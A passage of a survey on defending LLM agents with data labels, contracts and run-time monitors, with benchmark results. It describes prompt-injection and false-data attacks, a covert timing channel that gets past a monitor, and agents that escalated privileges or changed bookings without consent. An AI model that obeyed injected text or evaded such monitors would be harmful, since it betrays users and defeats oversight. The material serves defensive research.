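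### FIDES: choosing when to look

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, lets the planning model proceed one step at a time. It hides a tool's result behind a variable name only if showing the result would make the model's context less trusted. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, query it through a second model that has no tools, or open it. If the planning model opens an untrusted variable, its context becomes untrusted and the monitor restricts what the model can do afterwards.

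FIDES can also limit how much the planning model learns. Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model asks the second model a yes-or-no question and opens only the answer. An attacker can make the answer wrong, but can hardly fit an instruction into one bit, so a policy may accept the risk. The second model then extracts the date and time, and the planning model passes these to the calendar without reading them. This relaxes the first rule slightly, since an untrusted email now influences whether the event exists. (Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests, because few of the tasks needed it.)

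### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking about false data

Hiding text from the planner stops injected instructions, but false information of the kind used in the "Buy Now" attack can still end up in an email or a payment. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2025) calls this a *data injection*. For example, a user asks an agent to send a colleague a summary of the news, and the agent includes a phishing link from one of the articles.

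Prompt Flow Integrity divides the work between a trusted agent with full permissions and an untrusted agent with few or none. The untrusted agent may still have some tools, such as web search or a command line confined to public files. The trusted agent sees untrusted data only as labels such as "#DATA0". The system alerts the user in two situations:

- The trusted agent is about to use untrusted data in an operation that the untrusted agent could not perform, such as sending an email, or in its final answer.
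- The trusted agent wants to follow untrusted text as an instruction, such as the installation steps on a web page.

The alert shows the data, its source and its intended use. Alerting the user allows data-dependent tasks that CaMeL rules out, but the protection depends on the user's judgment. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that users may lack the expertise to decide or may approve everything for convenience.

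### SEAgent: rules across several agents

Another agent can also be a confused deputy. If the family's agent may not open the bank statement but can message an accounting agent that may, it can ask that agent for the contents. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent to control these exchanges as well as tool calls. It uses *mandatory access control*, in which a central policy sets rules that the agents cannot change. Every agent, tool and database has fixed security attributes, and the monitor records the flow of information between them as a graph. The policy lists which paths through the graph the monitor should allow, block or refer to the user.

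Ji and colleagues define *privilege escalation* as any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires. The definition covers injections, poisoned databases and misled agents, but nobody usually knows the minimal set in advance, so SEAgent relies on policies that somebody has to write. It also assumes that agents escalate only when an attacker prompts them to. The experiments by Yang and colleagues in the previous section give reason to doubt this, because their agents chose an administrator's command after an ordinary connection error.

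### What the tests found

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind many of the results so far, has 97 ordinary tasks in four settings. One program checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal, and another checks whether it completed the user's task.

AgentDojo has no security labels, so Costa and colleagues added them. They labelled every type of field that an attack targets as untrusted, even when a particular email was harmless. Kim and colleagues changed 10 of the tasks to draw on untrusted data and added 97 data injections, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

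| System | Model | Successful attacks without defence | Successful attacks with defence | Tasks completed without defence | Tasks completed with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 152 injections | 0 | 84% | 50% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | GPT-4o | 81% of tasks | 0% | 81% | 62% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | GPT-4o-mini | 64% of tasks | 0% | 64% | 48% |
| Prompt Flow Integrity | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 39% of tasks | 0% | 80% | 65% |
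| Prompt Flow Integrity | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 47% of tasks | 0% | 65% | 47% |

The completion figures are for runs without an attack, and those for FIDES are averages over the four settings.

The label checks are the reason no attack succeeded against FIDES. When Costa and colleagues added the checks to an ordinary agent, no attack succeeded there either, but the agent completed only 42% of tasks. With the checks switched off, FIDES let 21 injections through. The checks therefore provide the security, while hiding text behind variables mostly helps the agent complete more tasks under them. FIDES's completion rate stayed at about 50% under attack, while the undefended agent's fell from 84% to 72%.

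Both groups' counts of zero successful attacks depend on what they counted as a success. AgentDojo recorded three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and judged that none was real. The cases they excluded across all the agents included attacks that the policy had blocked, Slack messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed a text but not the agent's actions. Kim and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the system alerted the user, since the user might refuse. A user who approves every alert would get much less protection.

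False data need separate attention because a model that is much better at resisting injected instructions may be only slightly better at resisting false data. Among undefended agents, injected instructions succeeded in 73% of tasks with GPT-4o and 12% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while false data succeeded in 45% and 38%, respectively.

All the models in these tests date from 2024. Newer models should also allow zero successful attacks, because software outside the model does the blocking. Completion rates will probably improve. When Costa and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES went from completing 41% of travel tasks to 68%. Kim and colleagues examined 108 tasks that the ordinary agent completed but Prompt Flow Integrity did not. About three-quarters failed because the model misused the data labels or asked the untrusted agent the wrong question. Prompt Flow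 Integrity also took 63% longer on AgentDojo and used almost twice as much text.

Ji and colleagues report that no attack succeeded against SEAgent on AgentDojo or on InjecAgent, another set of injection tests, and that SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent. However, they measured task completion on two other benchmarks, API-Bank and AWS, so the results don't show that SEAgent avoids the losses in task completion that FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity had on AgentDojo.

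### Counting approvals as well as tasks

Kolluri and colleagues, whose group at Microsoft overlaps with the FIDES team, write that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. But they argue that the comparison with an undefended agent is unfair, because the defended agent has to finish without human help, while the undefended one takes risky actions that would often need a person's approval in a real product. They propose measuring the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* approvals, for different values of *k*.

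They also built Prudentia, an agent that extends FIDES by giving the planning model the labels and the policy, so that it can avoid plans the monitor would block. Prudentia can also ask the user to *endorse* a piece of data, that is, declare it trusted. If a harmless email lists ten tasks that each need a trusted action, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, Prudentia completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals, and reduced total approvals by a factor of up to 1.9.

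Fewer approvals should make users more attentive to each one. But an endorsement covers the whole email, so a user who overlooks a hidden instruction has approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals only in runs without attacks and assumed the user would grant them, so they did not measure how well people spot a bad email.

### Wrong content in a permitted action

A permitted action can still have the wrong content. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises three emails and sends the summary to a coworker. One email contains an instruction for the second model to write an empty summary. The planning model never receives this instruction, the message goes to the right person, and every check passes even though the summary is empty.

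A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but then the agent could no longer summarise ordinary email. Prompt Flow Integrity instead shows the text to the user, who may not notice what is missing.

The model can also make a poor decision without breaking any rule. In one AgentDojo banking task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions from the model because strangers can write them. The model treated a transaction as suspicious because the amount was large, and changed the password without reading the description. No untrusted data had influenced the decision, so the monitor allowed the change, and the benchmark counted the task as a success.

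### Labels that spread, and labels that are wrong

Labels only become stricter as an agent combines data. If it draws on ten documents with different permitted readers, only people allowed to read all ten can see the result, and there might be no such person. Integrity labels have the same problem. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks require the agent to read a file and act on it. Opening the file makes the context untrusted, so FIDES blocks the payment as intended, but a user who wants to pay a bill sees only that the agent has failed.

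One remedy is to label more precisely. Costa and colleagues cite a method by Siddiqui and others for finding the messages that influenced a model's answer and regenerating the answer from those messages alone, so that it carries only their labels. The other remedy is to let somebody relax a label, as Prudentia does for trust. Kolluri and colleagues chose not to allow this for secrecy labels, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the situation, and they prefer to ask about each call.

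The guarantee also depends on correct labels. FIDES infers who may read an email from its sender and recipients, although somebody may have shared it more widely. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Prompt Flow Integrity trusted a few news sites and every website with a .gov or .edu address, so any text an attacker managed to post on a university's website would have reached the trusted agent directly. Costa and colleagues say a document could be relabeled as trusted once an injection detector has passed it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee.

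### Data that reveal more than the task needs

Labels control who receives data, but not what the recipient can infer from it. The consulate needs the passport scan to process the visa, but the scan also shows the traveller's age and place of birth. It would be better to send only what the purpose requires, but Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* that this is often impossible for one kind of data sharing.

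They consider a user who has data *X*, such as a photograph, and wants a service to predict a label *Y*, such as whether the person is smiling. The user sends a processed version *Z*, known as a *representation*, in the hope that it reveals *Y* and nothing else. The service will learn *Y* in any case, along with anything that follows from it. The representation therefore satisfies least privilege with parameter *γ* if, for every attribute *S* of the data,

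Pr[guessing *S* correctly from *Z* and *Y*] / Pr[guessing *S* correctly from *Y*] ≤ 2ᵞ.

A *γ* of zero means that *Z* reveals nothing beyond the label. Usefulness is measurable on the same scale:

*I*(*Y*; *Z*) = log₂ ( Pr[predicting *Y* correctly from *Z*] / Pr[guessing *Y* correctly without *Z*] ).

The theorem assumes that every possible label has a probability above zero for every input. If so, no representation can satisfy least privilege with parameter *γ* and also have *I*(*Y*; *Z*) > *γ*. For example, if the service guesses the label correctly 50% of the time without the representation and 80% with it, the ratio of the second figure to the first is 1.6. No limit below 1.6 can then hold for every attribute, however the user produced the representation.

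In experiments with 13,143 photographs of faces, Stadler and colleagues trained models to predict one of twelve attributes, such as smiling or heavy make-up. For every task, the model's representation revealed more about some other attribute than about the intended one. When they trained the model to hide that attribute, another took its place.

The theorem does not establish which attribute leaks, or that the leak is harmful. It also doesn't apply if the data determine the label exactly, because the user can then compute the answer and send only that. For example, if the consulate only needs to know whether the traveller is over 18, the family's agent can work this out from the passport and send "yes". If the consulate wants features for predicting whether the traveller will overstay, the answer is uncertain, and the theorem's assumption is realistic. The theorem is about representations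 used for prediction. It doesn't limit how far an agent's permissions can be cut, since a file that the agent never opens or sends reveals nothing through the agent.

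## What can a machine-checkable contract say, and what can a monitor enforce?

Labels on data limit who can influence an action and who can receive information, but they don't limit how often an agent acts or in what order. A formal contract can combine all of these limits. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (David, Guarnieri and Gervais, 2026) develops such contracts for AI agents that test websites for weaknesses. A general ban on attacks would make these agents useless, because they have to attack the client's site without attacking anyone else's.

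In their main example, a client authorises a security firm's agent to test every subdomain of example.com, such as login.example.com. The agent may send a total of 10,000 web requests, using only GET and HEAD, which fetch a page or information about it. It may not send POST requests, which submit data such as a login form. It may not open local files or start other programs, and it may send reports only to the operator's dashboard.

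### The parts of an alignment contract

The agreement leaves some cases unclear. For example, files.example.com might be another company's server or a machine on a private network. In David and colleagues' design, software therefore applies fixed rules for such cases when it converts the domain names into network addresses, before the test starts.

The contract governs *effects*, which are actions that reach outside the agent, such as sending a network request, opening a file or starting a program. It has four main parts:

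- **Scope:** the targets the agent may act on.
- **Effects:** the kinds of action that are allowed and forbidden, where a prohibition overrides a permission.
- **Budgets:** a maximum *B*(*r*) for each resource *r*, with a rule for counting what each action costs.
- **Disclosure rules:** which kinds of information may go to which destinations.

The monitor keeps a record *e*₁, …, *e*ₙ of the effects it has let through. A new effect *e* may run only if it passes five checks:

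1. The target of *e* is in scope.
2. The contract allows this kind of effect.
3. The contract does not forbid it.
4. For every resource *r*, costᵣ(*e*) + costᵣ(*e*₁) + … + costᵣ(*e*ₙ) ≤ *B*(*r*).
5. Every disclosure that *e* declares goes to a permitted destination.

David and colleagues apply these checks to six requests:

| Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| GET api.example.com/users | Allowed | It passes all five checks |
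| HEAD login.example.com | Allowed | It passes all five checks |
| GET api.example.com/admin, which redirects to admin.example-corp.com | Allowed | The address in the request is in scope |
| GET admin.example-corp.com | Refused | The new address is out of scope |
| POST api.example.com/login, with an attack in the form | Refused | The contract does not allow POST |
| GET evil.com, with the agent's findings in the address | Refused | The target and the destination are both out of bounds |

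The agent attempts the last request because a page on the tested site contains a hidden instruction to send all findings to evil.com. The monitor doesn't have to recognise the injection, because the request would fail the scope check regardless of why the agent made it.

Only requests that run count towards the budget. After these six requests, the agent has used 3 of its 10,000. If it later reaches 9,999, the monitor allows one more request, because 9,999 + 1 ≤ 10,000, and refuses every request after that.

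The contract can only distinguish between effects by what is recorded about them. This version records the server and the request type but not the page, so the contract cannot allow "/users" and forbid "/admin". If the client's site is badly built and deletes an account whenever somebody opens a certain page, a GET request for that page would pass all five checks.

### The soundness theorem and its assumption

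Let *P* be any finite list of effects that an agent proposes, and let Run(*P*) be those that the monitor lets through. David and colleagues prove that

for every finite *P*, Run(*P*) satisfies the contract,

which means that every effect in Run(*P*) passes the five checks, given the effects before it. The proof goes through the list one effect at a time. An empty record satisfies the contract. If the monitor refuses an effect, the record stays the same, and if it allows one, it adds an effect that has just passed the checks. David and colleagues also verified the theorem with Lean 4, a proof checker.

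The theorem follows almost directly from how they define the monitor. It is still useful because it holds for every *P*, so it needs no assumption about the agent, which may be faulty, hijacked or deliberately deceptive. Ciliberto and colleagues prove a similar theorem for contracts that require a proof for each call.

It is harder to tell whether the record matches what the agent really does. David and colleagues assume that every real effect appears to the monitor as a correct event, and that the monitor decides before the effect happens. They call this the *Effect Observability Assumption*. For disclosures, the software that describes each event must also report every information flow that the contract is meant to control.

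Whether the assumption holds depends on where the monitor runs. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a monitor in the operating system can see which server a request goes to, but not whether it is a GET or a POST. To enforce this contract, the monitor has to read the request before it is encrypted, for example inside the web tool itself. David and colleagues provide the model and the proofs, but no working monitor or tests against attacks.

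David and colleagues show that if tools can be arbitrary programs, no method of inspecting them in advance can correctly classify every one, so a firm cannot rely on perfect inspection instead of monitoring. Someone could write a tool that first runs another program and performs a forbidden effect only if that program finishes. A perfect inspector could then determine whether any program eventually finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. An inspector can avoid approving harmful tools by rejecting every tool it cannot clear, but it will also reject some harmless ones. The monitor doesn't have this problem because it only has to judge each effect as a tool attempts it.

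### Stricter and combined contracts

The security firm may want tighter limits than the client's, such as 5,000 requests to api.example.com only. A contract *refines* another if it is at least as strict in every part and counts costs and disclosures in the same way. David and colleagues prove that any run satisfying the stricter contract also satisfies the looser one. The client can therefore compare the two contracts once and doesn't need to check the firm's runs separately.

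Two contracts can also apply together. The combined contract keeps only the targets, effects and disclosures that both allow, includes every prohibition from either, and takes the lower of each pair of budgets. If the client allows 10,000 requests and the firm allows 8,000, the combined limit is 8,000. Any run that satisfies the combined contract satisfies both originals, but David and colleagues do not claim the reverse.

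This result requires both contracts to track the same resources and count them the same way. Suppose the client counts every request as 1, but the firm counts a request to the fragile login server as 10. The combined contract uses the first contract's count, here the client's, so 1,000 login requests count as 1,000 and pass. The firm would count them as 10,000, which is over its limit of 8,000.

### What is provable and what is not

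David and colleagues divide threats into three groups. The monitor provably keeps the agent within its scope, allowed effects and budgets. It also provably controls declared disclosures, but this guarantee is limited if the attacker can see everything the agent sends to the tested site, because the requests themselves reveal information.

They say a system can only mitigate harmful content inside an allowed request. For instance, if a contract allowed POST requests to a login form, an agent could submit a damaging database command through the form. A classifier or a person might notice the command, but neither is guaranteed to.

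The theorem doesn't cover information that the agent hides inside permitted content or in the timing of its requests. For example, an agent could send a secret to an allowed server by waiting one second between requests for each 0 and two seconds for each 1. The theorem also doesn't protect against mistakes in the contract, so if the operator enters the wrong domain, the monitor will let the agent attack it.

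### Why a monitor cannot guarantee delivery

"Never pay twice" and "the goods will arrive" are both reasonable terms for a purchase, but a monitor can enforce only the first. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes precisely which policies a program can enforce by watching another program run and stopping it, and all of them are *safety properties*.

The reason is that a monitor sees only what has happened so far. If it stops a run after the sequence of events *u*, it has to stop every run that begins with *u*, since it can't tell them apart. Stopping is therefore justified only if no continuation of *u* could comply with the policy. As Basin (2012) summarises the result, nothing bad may happen at any point in a run that complies. In symbols, a policy is a safety property if

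every run that violates it begins with some finite sequence *u* such that every continuation of *u* violates it.

A monitor can enforce the rule "never pay twice for the same order" by blocking the second payment and letting everything else continue. It can act at that point because nothing the agent does later could undo the violation. A requirement that something good eventually happens, such as the goods arriving, is a *liveness property*, and no finite delay proves that it has failed. Goods that haven't arrived after 30 days may still arrive on day 31. Stopping the agent would not help, because it might be about to follow up with the seller.

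A deadline turns delivery into a safety property. If the goods are due by 1 June, a violation is certain once that day ends without delivery. The monitor can detect this violation but not prevent it, because it controls the agent's tool calls and not the courier. But it can enforce a related rule about the agent, such as "never pay before the courier has confirmed delivery", which protects the buyer's money but doesn't ensure that the goods arrive.

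Noninterference, the strict secrecy property from the previous section, is also not a safety property. It compares two runs with different secrets, and a monitor observes only one run.

Schneider's result covers monitors that stop runs. David and colleagues note that monitors with more power, such as those that can insert actions, can enforce some policies that are not safety properties. For example, a monitor could send a receipt that the agent failed to send.

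### ContrAgent: rules on the order of calls

Many business rules concern the order of actions. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "next" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. Its system, ContrAgent, converts each rule into an automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as events occur.

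One ContrAgent contract requires approval before any refund and limits refunds to $42. Its automaton tracks only whether approval has been given and whether the agent has broken the rule. If the agent has approval and proposes a $50 refund, the automaton would move to the "broken" state, so ContrAgent blocks the call before it runs.

Each contract also has an *assumption* about the agent's surroundings, for example that a policy service supplies valid authorisations. If that assumption fails, ContrAgent reports a problem with the service, not the agent.

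ContrAgent can express some obligations, but it can't force the agent to meet them. For example, if a rule says that every refund must eventually be followed by a confirmation, the contract stays pending after a refund. ContrAgent reminds the agent at the end of the session and records a violation if the agent still sends no confirmation. A stronger rule requires the confirmation to be the agent's next action. This lets the monitor block any other action, but the agent may still do nothing.

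Xiao and colleagues tested the system with Gemini 2.5 Flash on SOPBench, a benchmark with written procedures for banks, hotels, libraries and four other settings. They used 40 tasks from each setting, including both tasks the procedures permit and tasks they forbid.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% |
| Rules in the agent's instructions | 64% | 94% |
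| Second model judging each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

Written instructions worked worst for complicated procedures. On tasks with ten or more rules, agents that had the rules in their instructions completed only 18% of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's rate never fell below 77%. With a weaker model, instructions alone blocked 45% of forbidden tasks, and ContrAgent still blocked 98%. However, SOPBench supplies its procedures in a structured form that software can convert directly, so these results are weak evidence of how well ContrAgent would handle rules that someone must first translate from ordinary prose.

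ContrAgent was less effective against prompt injection. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded AgentDojo attacks on 22 models, it reduced the share that succeeded from 18.0% to 5.3%. A version with rules learned from the same attacks reached 1.7%, but that figure doesn't show how the version would handle new attacks. Of the attacks that succeeded, 82% involved no harmful tool call, for example because the agent put the attacker's text in its reply. The rest used tool calls with legitimate-looking values.

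Rules about the order of actions can also reveal failures that a check of the final result misses. On another customer-service benchmark, τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 passed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, depending on the setting, but for every one of those tasks it broke a procedural rule in at least one attempt. However, many of these failures come from a single rule about format, which forbids the agent from writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke that rule in 97% to 99% of its passing runs.

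### SOTERIA: checking the plan first

A monitor can block a bad call and still leave the agent stuck. For example, an agent might cancel a customer's old flight before discovering that the monitor won't let it book the new one. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by making the agent write a plan with all its branches, and software checks the plan before the agent calls any tool.

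In one example, the plan looks up a reservation, cancels it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and otherwise declines. The airline also requires the agent to confirm that the customer hasn't already flown any part of the trip. The verifier finds a path that reaches the cancellation without this check and sends the plan back for repair. It also checks that every tool call meets that tool's conditions and that the plan can't get stuck halfway.

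Because the verifier checks complete paths, it can require a later action, such as reading a file back after writing it. This is consistent with Schneider's theorem, which is about monitors that check a run as it happens. SOTERIA also checks each call at run time and blocks those that break a rule, because the agent may depart from its plan and some plans don't pass verification within the allowed number of attempts.

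In tests on 207 tasks with four models, SOTERIA had no violations. The best alternative tested avoided violations in 93% of tasks. SOTERIA also completed more tasks. With Claude Opus 4.6, it completed 88.0% of airline tasks, while the best alternative completed 56.0% without breaking a rule. For retail, the figures were 90.4% and 46.5%. On long tasks with files and terminals, SOTERIA completed only 18.6%, compared with 11.6% for the best alternative.

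The absence of violations comes from the run-time monitor. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini, 20% of tasks had a violation when plans were verified but the monitor was off. Adding the monitor eliminated these violations and raised the completion rate from 50% to 60%. "No violations" refers only to the 24 to 41 formulas that He and colleagues wrote for each benchmark with a language model's help. Some of these formulas initially mistranslated the policies, and the team corrected the mistakes they found while auditing the results.

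Planning makes conversations more expensive because the agent makes a new plan after each customer message. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80, compared with $0.32 without safeguards. The file and terminal tasks needed only one plan each and became cheaper, at $0.43 instead of $0.97.

### Budgets shared between agents

Ye and Tan (2026), in *Agent Contracts*, describe a research system in which two of four agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days. The bill came to $47,000. Their contracts specify an agent's inputs, outputs and tools, the resources and time it may use, and the conditions for success and for stopping. When an agent hires others, it divides its budget *B* into shares *b*₁, …, *b*ₙ, subject to a conservation law:

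*b*₁ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*.

This law doesn't by itself keep the agents within the budget. Models process text in units called tokens, and Ye and Tan point out that the monitor can count the tokens a call used only after the call has finished. Suppose a coordinating agent has 100,000 tokens. It gives 40,000 to a researcher, 30,000 to an analyst and 20,000 to a writer, and keeps 10,000 in reserve. The researcher has used 31,000 tokens when it starts a call that uses another 25,000, so it has used 56,000 before the monitor can halt it. If the analyst and the writer use their full shares, the total is 106,000, even though the original division obeyed the law.

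The same overrun happened in Ye and Tan's tests, where an agent with a 40,000-token budget had used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. They report no violations of the conservation law in 50 trials, but that result concerns how the system divided the budget, not what each agent spent.

A hard limit has to allow for the most expensive outcome, as with the hotel's booking fee in the first section. If *m* is the largest number of tokens a call could use, the monitor should allow it only if

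tokens already used + *m* ≤ *b*.

The coordinator could therefore cap the researcher's next call at 9,000 tokens, including the text the researcher sends to the model. The researcher would then stay within its 40,000-token limit, but the model might have to stop in the middle of an answer.

Ye and Tan also gave agents 70 programming problems. Contracts reduced average use from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, a saving of 90%. The agents solved 52.9% of the problems with contracts and 60.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The likely causes of the saving are that agents with contracts had at most three rounds of revision instead of six and that their instructions told them how much of the budget remained. The 50,000-token limit can't explain the saving, because the reported spread of results is too small for any run to have reached it.

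### Contracts that hold with a certain probability

Some requirements, such as staying on topic over a long conversation, can't be reduced to a yes-or-no test on each call. Bhardwaj's Agent Behavioral Contracts allow for such requirements. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) summarises these contracts as a combination of conditions for starting, strict and flexible rules on behaviour, governance policies, and ways to recover from a lapse. Three numbers define compliance: the required probability *p*, the tolerated deviation *δ*, and the number of steps *k* the agent has to recover.

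This allows contracts to cover behaviour that no exact rule can describe. But as with trained refusals, a high compliance rate does not guarantee compliance under attack.

The probability of full compliance also falls when agents work together. If ten agents each comply with probability 0.95 and their failures are independent, all ten comply with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. But agents that use the same model may fail for the same reasons, so independence is a risky assumption. Without it, the individual rates guarantee only that all ten comply at least 50% of the time. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* studies combined reliability. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) argues that, for some groups of people and agents, contracts on each individual are structurally insufficient to establish who is accountable.

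He et al. compared SOTERIA with several alternatives, including Agent Behavioral Contracts. With these contracts, between 52% and 93% of tasks were free of violations, depending on the model and benchmark. On airline tasks, two of the four models did slightly worse with the contracts than with no safeguards. These figures come from SOTERIA's developers, so they are not a neutral assessment.

### Concordat: a protocol for one agent's session

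A contract can also describe a whole conversation as a *protocol*, which specifies the possible stages and the actions available at each. Programming languages have long had a version of this called *session types*, which let a computer check in advance that a program sends and receives messages in the agreed order. A language model can't be checked this way, so *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) enforces the protocol while the model runs.

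In one example, a refund agent starts with a single tool, which verifies the customer's identity. If verification succeeds, the agent gets a tool for proposing a refund, which a human then has to approve or reject. At each stage, Concordat shows the model only the allowed tools and rejects any other call. Before the agent runs, Concordat checks that every stage can lead to an outcome.

Concordat also checks new versions of an agent against the original. If a programmer writes a "fast refund" agent that skips the human approval, it rejects the program and lists the missing steps.

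Sikaroudi tested a simple protocol on 50 airline tasks, with the rule that the customer must say "yes" before the agent changes a booking. The simulated customers first resisted, with replies such as "just do it and stop asking". An ordinary agent made changes without a "yes" in 13 of 50 runs with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 with Claude Haiku 5.5. With Concordat, no run had an unconfirmed change, and the number of completed tasks did not differ significantly. When the customers cooperated, the ordinary agent followed the rule too. In the first set of Haiku runs, the benchmark's own scoring gave full marks to 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change, because the final booking was correct.

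Concordat's result of zero was guaranteed because the monitor and the scoring used the same test for consent. Both looked for a word such as "yes" in the customer's last message. Sikaroudi acknowledges that "yes, but not that one" would pass. A match also unlocks every tool that changes bookings, so the agent isn't limited to the change the customer agreed to. For real use, he recommends a structured confirmation, such as a button.

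Concordat can also divide an agent's budget when the agent hands over work. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could increase its own allowance by handing another agent a negative budget. A later version fixed this bug.

### Message sequence charts: a protocol for several agents

A group of agents can get stuck even when each one follows its own rules. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) addresses this with a type of diagram from telecommunications that has a vertical line for each participant and arrows for the messages between them. A designer writes one workflow for the whole group, and software derives a separate program for each agent.

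In their example, a planning agent writes a plan and decides whether it needs review. If it does, the planner sends it to a human reviewer, who sends comments to a coordinator. Either way, the planner sends the plan to an agent that carries it out and reports the result to the coordinator. If the coordinator took messages as they arrived, it could take the result before the reviewer's comments, and the workflow could not then finish correctly. The derived programs prevent this by having the planner tell the coordinator whether to expect a review. If there is one, the coordinator waits for the comments before it takes the result.

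Bollig and colleagues prove that the derived programs never reach a *deadlock*, in which agents wait for each other and none can continue. They checked their results with Lean 4. The guarantee holds even if a language model writes the workflow during the task, as long as the workflow follows the grammar and the message types match.

The proof treats every model call, tool call and human decision as a step with an unknown result, so it doesn't cover what the messages contain. The reviewer may approve a bad plan, or may never reply and leave the coordinator waiting. The proof also doesn't show that the designer put the steps in a sensible order. In this example, one agent carries out the plan while the human is still reviewing it, so a warning could come too late. A designer who wants approval first has to put it before the action in the workflow, and the derived programs will then keep that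 order.

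## How does an agent prove that an action keeps the contract?

The monitors described so far determine whether a call complies, so their rules have to be simple enough for a program to decide when the call is made. A monitor can enforce harder requirements if the agent supplies a proof that the call complies and the monitor only checks it. Two systems from the 1990s divided the work this way, one for running programs written by strangers and the other for granting access to files.

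### Proof-carrying code

A computer can safely run a program from an untrusted source if the program comes with a suitable proof, as Necula showed in *Proof-Carrying Code* in 1997. The computer's owner first publishes a safety policy, for example a rule about which parts of memory a stranger's program may read. The rest takes three steps:

1. The programmer derives a *verification condition* from the program. This is a logical formula that, if true, guarantees that the program obeys the policy. The programmer proves the formula and sends the proof along with the program.
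2. The computer derives the verification condition again from the program it received, and checks that the proof establishes exactly that formula.
3. If the proof is valid, the computer can run the program any number of times without further checks.

One of Necula's test cases was the packet filter, a small program that selects network messages, called packets, for an application. It runs inside the core of the operating system, where a wrong memory access could damage everything else on the machine. Suppose the system guarantees that every packet has at least 64 bytes. If a filter reads the 20th byte, its verification condition follows from 20 ≤ 64. If it reads the 100th byte, the condition fails for short packets, so no proof exists. The programmer can then add a test of the packet's length before the read, and the proof can rely on that test.

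Necula suggests adding such tests wherever they make a proof easier. Similarly, if an agent can't prove that a room with an open-ended resort fee fits the budget, it can look for a room with a fixed price.

The proof needs no signature. If somebody alters the program or the proof in transit, either the check fails or the proof is valid for the altered program, which is then also safe. A signature would only show who wrote the program, and even trusted programmers make mistakes.

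Each filter in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) had to be checked only once, which took 1 to 3 milliseconds. According to Necula, the filters then ran ten times as fast as equivalent ones for the Berkeley Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses as it runs. Part of the speedup came from using hand-tuned machine code instead of an interpreter.

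Finding the proofs was harder. A proof about a program with a loop needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true on every pass, and Necula called finding one a very difficult problem in general. He doubted that the approach would scale to programs of realistic size, and hoped that compilers could produce the proof while translating the program.

A proof can be about an AI agent's tool call alone, because each call is a small, definite request. It doesn't have to cover the language model that makes the agent's decisions, which nobody can analyse line by line the way Necula's programmer analyses a filter.

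### Proof-carrying authentication

In *Proof-Carrying Authentication*, Appel and Felten (1999) attached proofs to requests. In their example, Alice wants to read the file "foo" on Bob's server. Bob doesn't know Alice's cryptographic key, but he trusts Charlie to certify which key belongs to whom. Bob's security database holds three assumptions: Charlie's certificates are reliable, a certain key is Charlie's, and Alice may read foo.

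Alice sends a request signed with her own key, a certificate signed by Charlie, and a proof with these steps:

1. Charlie's key signed the certificate, so Charlie states that the other key is Alice's.
2. Charlie's certificates are reliable, so the other key is Alice's.
3. That key signed the request, so Alice is asking to read foo.
4. Alice may read foo, so the server can grant the request.

Bob's server could easily have found this proof without her help. But Appel and Felten wanted different organisations to define their own notions of a group, a delegation or an expiry date, and to prove the rules for these as lemmas. A server can then accept a rule it has never encountered, because it checks the lemma from basic principles. The logic that allows this is *undecidable*, which means that no algorithm can determine the truth of every statement in it. The server may therefore be unable to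 work out whether a request is justified, but it can still check a proof it is given. An earlier system, Taos, implemented only a decidable part of its logic so that the server could decide by itself.

This flexibility has drawbacks. Appel and Felten acknowledge that a simpler logic makes it easier to prove general facts about a system, for example that Alice can never access a particular file. Bob also has to tell Alice which assumptions apply to her, or she can't construct the proof.

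Some of those assumptions may change. A certificate can expire when Bob's clock reaches a set time, and a list of revoked certificates can be valid for only a short period, so that a proof has to use a recent list. Bauer, Schneider and Felten later built a system for websites on the same idea and measured its performance (*A General and Flexible Access-Control System for the Web*).

### The travel contract

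Permission to read a file is either granted or denied, but a hotel booking can fail, add a fee or still be in progress when something else changes. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore require a proof that covers everything a tool call might do. The agent runs inside their monitor, the *Airlock*, and can reach the outside world only through the contract's tools.

For the family's trip, the contract has three clauses that must hold at every instant:

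- The agent has committed at most 2,000 euros, including fees.
- Nobody but the designated consulate has received the passport.
- Every booked hotel has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

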